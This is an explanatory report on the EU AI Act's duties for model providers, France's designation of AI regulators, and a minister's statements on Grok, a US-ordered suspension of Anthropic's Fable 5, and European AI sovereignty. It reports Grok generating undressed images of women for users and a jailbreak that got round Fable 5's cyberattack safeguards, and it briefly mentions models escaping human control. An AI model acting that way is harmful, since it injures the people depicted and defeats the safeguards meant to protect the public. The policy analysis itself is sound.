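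A provider must tell companies that build on its model what the model can do and where it fails so that, for example, a start-up selling a recruitment tool can meet its own obligations. The provider must also keep a technical file on how it trained and tested the model, including the energy used, and the AI Office can ask to see this file.

The copyright policy and the summary of training data mainly help authors and publishers. The provider must respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining and publish a description of its main data sources. The description does not have to list every work, so a novelist may still not know whether the provider used a particular book. Providers of free, open-source models also have these two duties, but they can skip the technical file unless their model poses systemic risk.

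The extra testing and incident-reporting duties for the most capable models concern systemic risk. This means large-scale harm, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons, powerful cyberattacks or a loss of human control over the model.

A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply, while others must show it in their own way. Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

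The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

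The Commission's AI omnibus proposal did not change the duties, but it widened the AI Office's role. In February 2026, *AI Act Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) described this as an attempt to centralise supervision and reported widespread resistance in the European Parliament.

### France's choice of national authorities

National authorities supervise most of the products that companies build on these models, such as the start-up's recruitment tool. France was late to choose its authorities. Marie-Lise Housseau, the senator in charge of this part of a bill adapting French law to EU rules, complained that nobody could enforce the AI Act in France until the government named those authorities.

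The government responded with a series of amendments, which the Senate adopted on 17 February 2026. According to the Sénat's *Adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne* (2026), they divide the work among existing bodies, and the consumer protection directorate, the DGCCRF, coordinates them. Some examples:

| Use of AI | Authority in the Senate's text |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a person can repay a loan | ACPR, the banking and insurance supervisor |
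| Biometrics and democratic processes | CNIL, the data protection authority |
| AI-generated text, sound and video | Arcom, the media regulator |
| Medical devices | ANSM, the medicines agency |
| Toys, and techniques that manipulate people | DGCCRF |
| High-risk AI in the courts' own work | The Conseil d'État, the Cour de cassation and the Cour des comptes |

Housseau called the system complex but coherent. A bank supervisor already understands credit scoring, and the CNIL told her that it already had teams specialising in AI. Senator Thomas Dossus counted about fifteen authorities and thought that companies and citizens would struggle to navigate the system. He asked whether a single AI regulator would have been better, and proposed five authorities as a compromise. His objection is strongest for products that cross sectors. A talking toy could concern the DGCCRF because it is a toy, Arcom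 because it generates speech with AI, and the CNIL because it records children's voices.

Catherine Morin-Desailly, who sits on the CNIL, asked what resources the authorities would get and whether the amendments took account of the AI omnibus. Sébastien Martin, the minister delegate who defended the amendments, replied that the authorities could share technical experts and that he could hardly comment on the omnibus while negotiations continued. Le Hénanff did not present these amendments, so the debate shows the government's choice but not her own reasons for it.

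### Grok and the criminal law

Her clearest statement about a particular AI system concerned Grok, which users of the social network X were asking to undress women in photographs. On 13 January 2026 she told the National Assembly's economic affairs committee that this was "inadmissible" (unacceptable). She said the government went to court after every incident to seek penalties and the removal of illegal content. "Il n'y a pas d'impunité" (there is no impunity), she said, citing the maximum penalty for sexual deepfakes of three years in prison and a €75,000 fine.

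According to the Assemblée nationale, she had also called in her opening statement for "more innovative" ways to investigate and punish abuses, because of the challenges from some generative AI systems. She welcomed the Commission's €120 million fine against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Criminal law lets a court punish the person who publishes a fake image, which can discourage others. But the court can act only after the harm is done, and only if investigators can identify that person. Even if it orders X to remove the picture, other people may have saved copies. A safeguard in the chatbot can work earlier, by making Grok refuse to create the image.

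The EU later banned AI systems that produce "nudified" images, a ban France had reportedly pushed for in the Council. The French government's position therefore went further than the remedies Le Hénanff had described in January.

At that hearing she referred to the AI Act in an answer about electricity, saying that the Act took account of AI's effect on the environment. She did not mention the duties on model providers or the code of practice.

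### The "framework" and the suspended American models

On 15 June 2026 Le Hénanff told the radio station RTL that AI was not the "Far West" (Wild West). According to RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026), she said Europe had set up a "cadre" (framework) to control AI and was committed "à l'innovation et à la protection" (to innovation and protection).

She was right that Europe had rules, but much of the framework was not yet working. The Commission had to wait another seven weeks before it could fine model providers. The day after the interview, the European Parliament approved delaying the high-risk rules, a step she had supported.

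The interview took place three days after Anthropic, an American AI company, switched off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but kept its other models available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

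The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with tasks such as cyberattacks. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor software flaws that were already known. The company argued that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in restoring access, and the government did not publish its evidence. RTL's *Fin du bras de fer avec la Maison Blanche* (2026) reported that the government had lifted the restrictions by 1 July.

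### Would the suspension make Europe less dependent?

Le Hénanff said on RTL that the suspension would allow Europe to "réduire ses dépendances technologiques" (reduce its technological dependences). This could happen if it changed what customers buy. A French company that had built a product on Fable 5 and lost access overnight might now pay to keep a European model ready as a backup, and that money would help the European developer improve.

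*Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, calls the suspension a further step towards making such cut-offs normal, and argues for greater but still open European autonomy. Lescure, the economy minister, told the National Assembly that the order might backfire on Washington because it had forced companies everywhere, including American ones, to do without the model. The Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne* also records his promise of more investment in French and European AI.

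But the suspension had limited consequences, according to franceinfo's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), although it caused concern about the future. The French company could have switched to an older Anthropic model the same day and returned to Fable 5 less than three weeks later. At the G7 summit in Évian, leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the blocked models, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). This would make Europe's access more secure but still dependent on Washington's trust.

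Szczepanski (2026), in *Fable 5*, criticizes claims like Le Hénanff's most directly, arguing that Europe has plenty of plans and speeches about sovereignty but lacks the technological results to end its dependence. A cut-off gives customers a reason to want a European model, but they will switch only if it is good enough for their work.

The state can help by being an early customer. On 16 June David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, announced in an interview with Imperatrice (2026), *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, that all state employees would get several French-backed AI tools. The policy predates the suspension, since Le Hénanff told the National Assembly in January that she and Amiel were bringing Mistral's products into the ministries.

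In January she had also been more modest about the aim, saying she would be lying if she claimed that France could guarantee its independence in cloud computing, AI and data centres. The goal was to limit dependence at each stage of production, from rare earths to processors, and, where that was impossible, to protect networks and data.

### A French "third way"

On 4 November 2026 Le Hénanff defended a French "troisième voie" (third way) in AI before the Senate's economic affairs committee. Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi* summarises it as AI that is sustainable, inclusive and sovereign, and that does not depend on Chinese or American models. She again called for a European preference and wanted public purchasing to support French technology companies.

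Lescure had used the phrase "third way" differently in June. He meant a path between no regulation, which he too called the "Far West", and disorderly, unthinking regulation, with rules that would protect the most vulnerable and let a European industry grow. Le Hénanff's version, as Public Sénat describes it, is mainly about which AI France develops and buys.

She supported using public orders to keep technology companies in France before she took office. As a member of parliament, she wrote an article on military AI for *l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a magazine published by her party, Horizons. She argued that the defence ministry's orders were crucial because it was the only buyer in the defence market, and said some companies were leaving for the United States because they did not get enough orders. She warned that if the French state did not invest in its start-ups, foreign states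 would do so for their own benefit. The article did not discuss the AI Act.

### Which risks would each safeguard address?

Buying French AI would not in itself improve safety. A French model can help a criminal as easily as an American one if its developer has not tested it properly. The state could require safety tests when it buys AI, but that condition would be separate from the supplier's nationality.

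The table compares the AI Act's duties with the two approaches that Le Hénanff has emphasised.

| Risk | Duties on model providers | Penalties for harmful uses | European models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user makes a sexual deepfake | Can lead the provider to add safeguards, if the duties cover this risk | Can punish the person who publishes it, after the harm | Help only if their safeguards are better |
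| An attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's computers | Testing can reveal the danger before release, but users may get around the safeguards | Work only if the police can find and arrest the attacker | Do not stop the attacker from using another model |
| A foreign government cuts off access to a model | No effect | No effect | Offer a replacement, if they are good enough |

The hospital example also shows a limit of the provider duties. Anthropic said that before it released Fable 5, its own staff, outside specialists and two governments had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. The company still suspected that no developer could currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The AI Office can check whether a provider has tested its model seriously and fixed the problems it found, but it cannot eliminate the remaining risk.

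Penalties are least effective against the most severe risks. A prison sentence may deter someone from publishing a fake photograph, but it cannot undo a biological attack or affect a model that escapes its developer's control. The important safeguards against these dangers apply before a model is released.

Le Hénanff did not discuss either danger at the January hearing. The threats she listed included cyberattacks, economic espionage, information manipulation and harm to children. She said that digital regulation could be fully effective only at the international level, because companies would otherwise keep getting around it. She hoped that France's G7 presidency and the AI summit in India would produce concrete results, but did not say what an international agreement should require from the developers of advanced models.

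Her party's magazine does not show her opinion on this. Le Hénanff's article in it dealt with computing power, data sharing and funding for the armed forces. In the same issue, the scientist Aurélie Jean dismissed the idea that AI could exterminate humanity, and Édouard Philippe, the party's founder, said he did not much believe that AI would turn against people.
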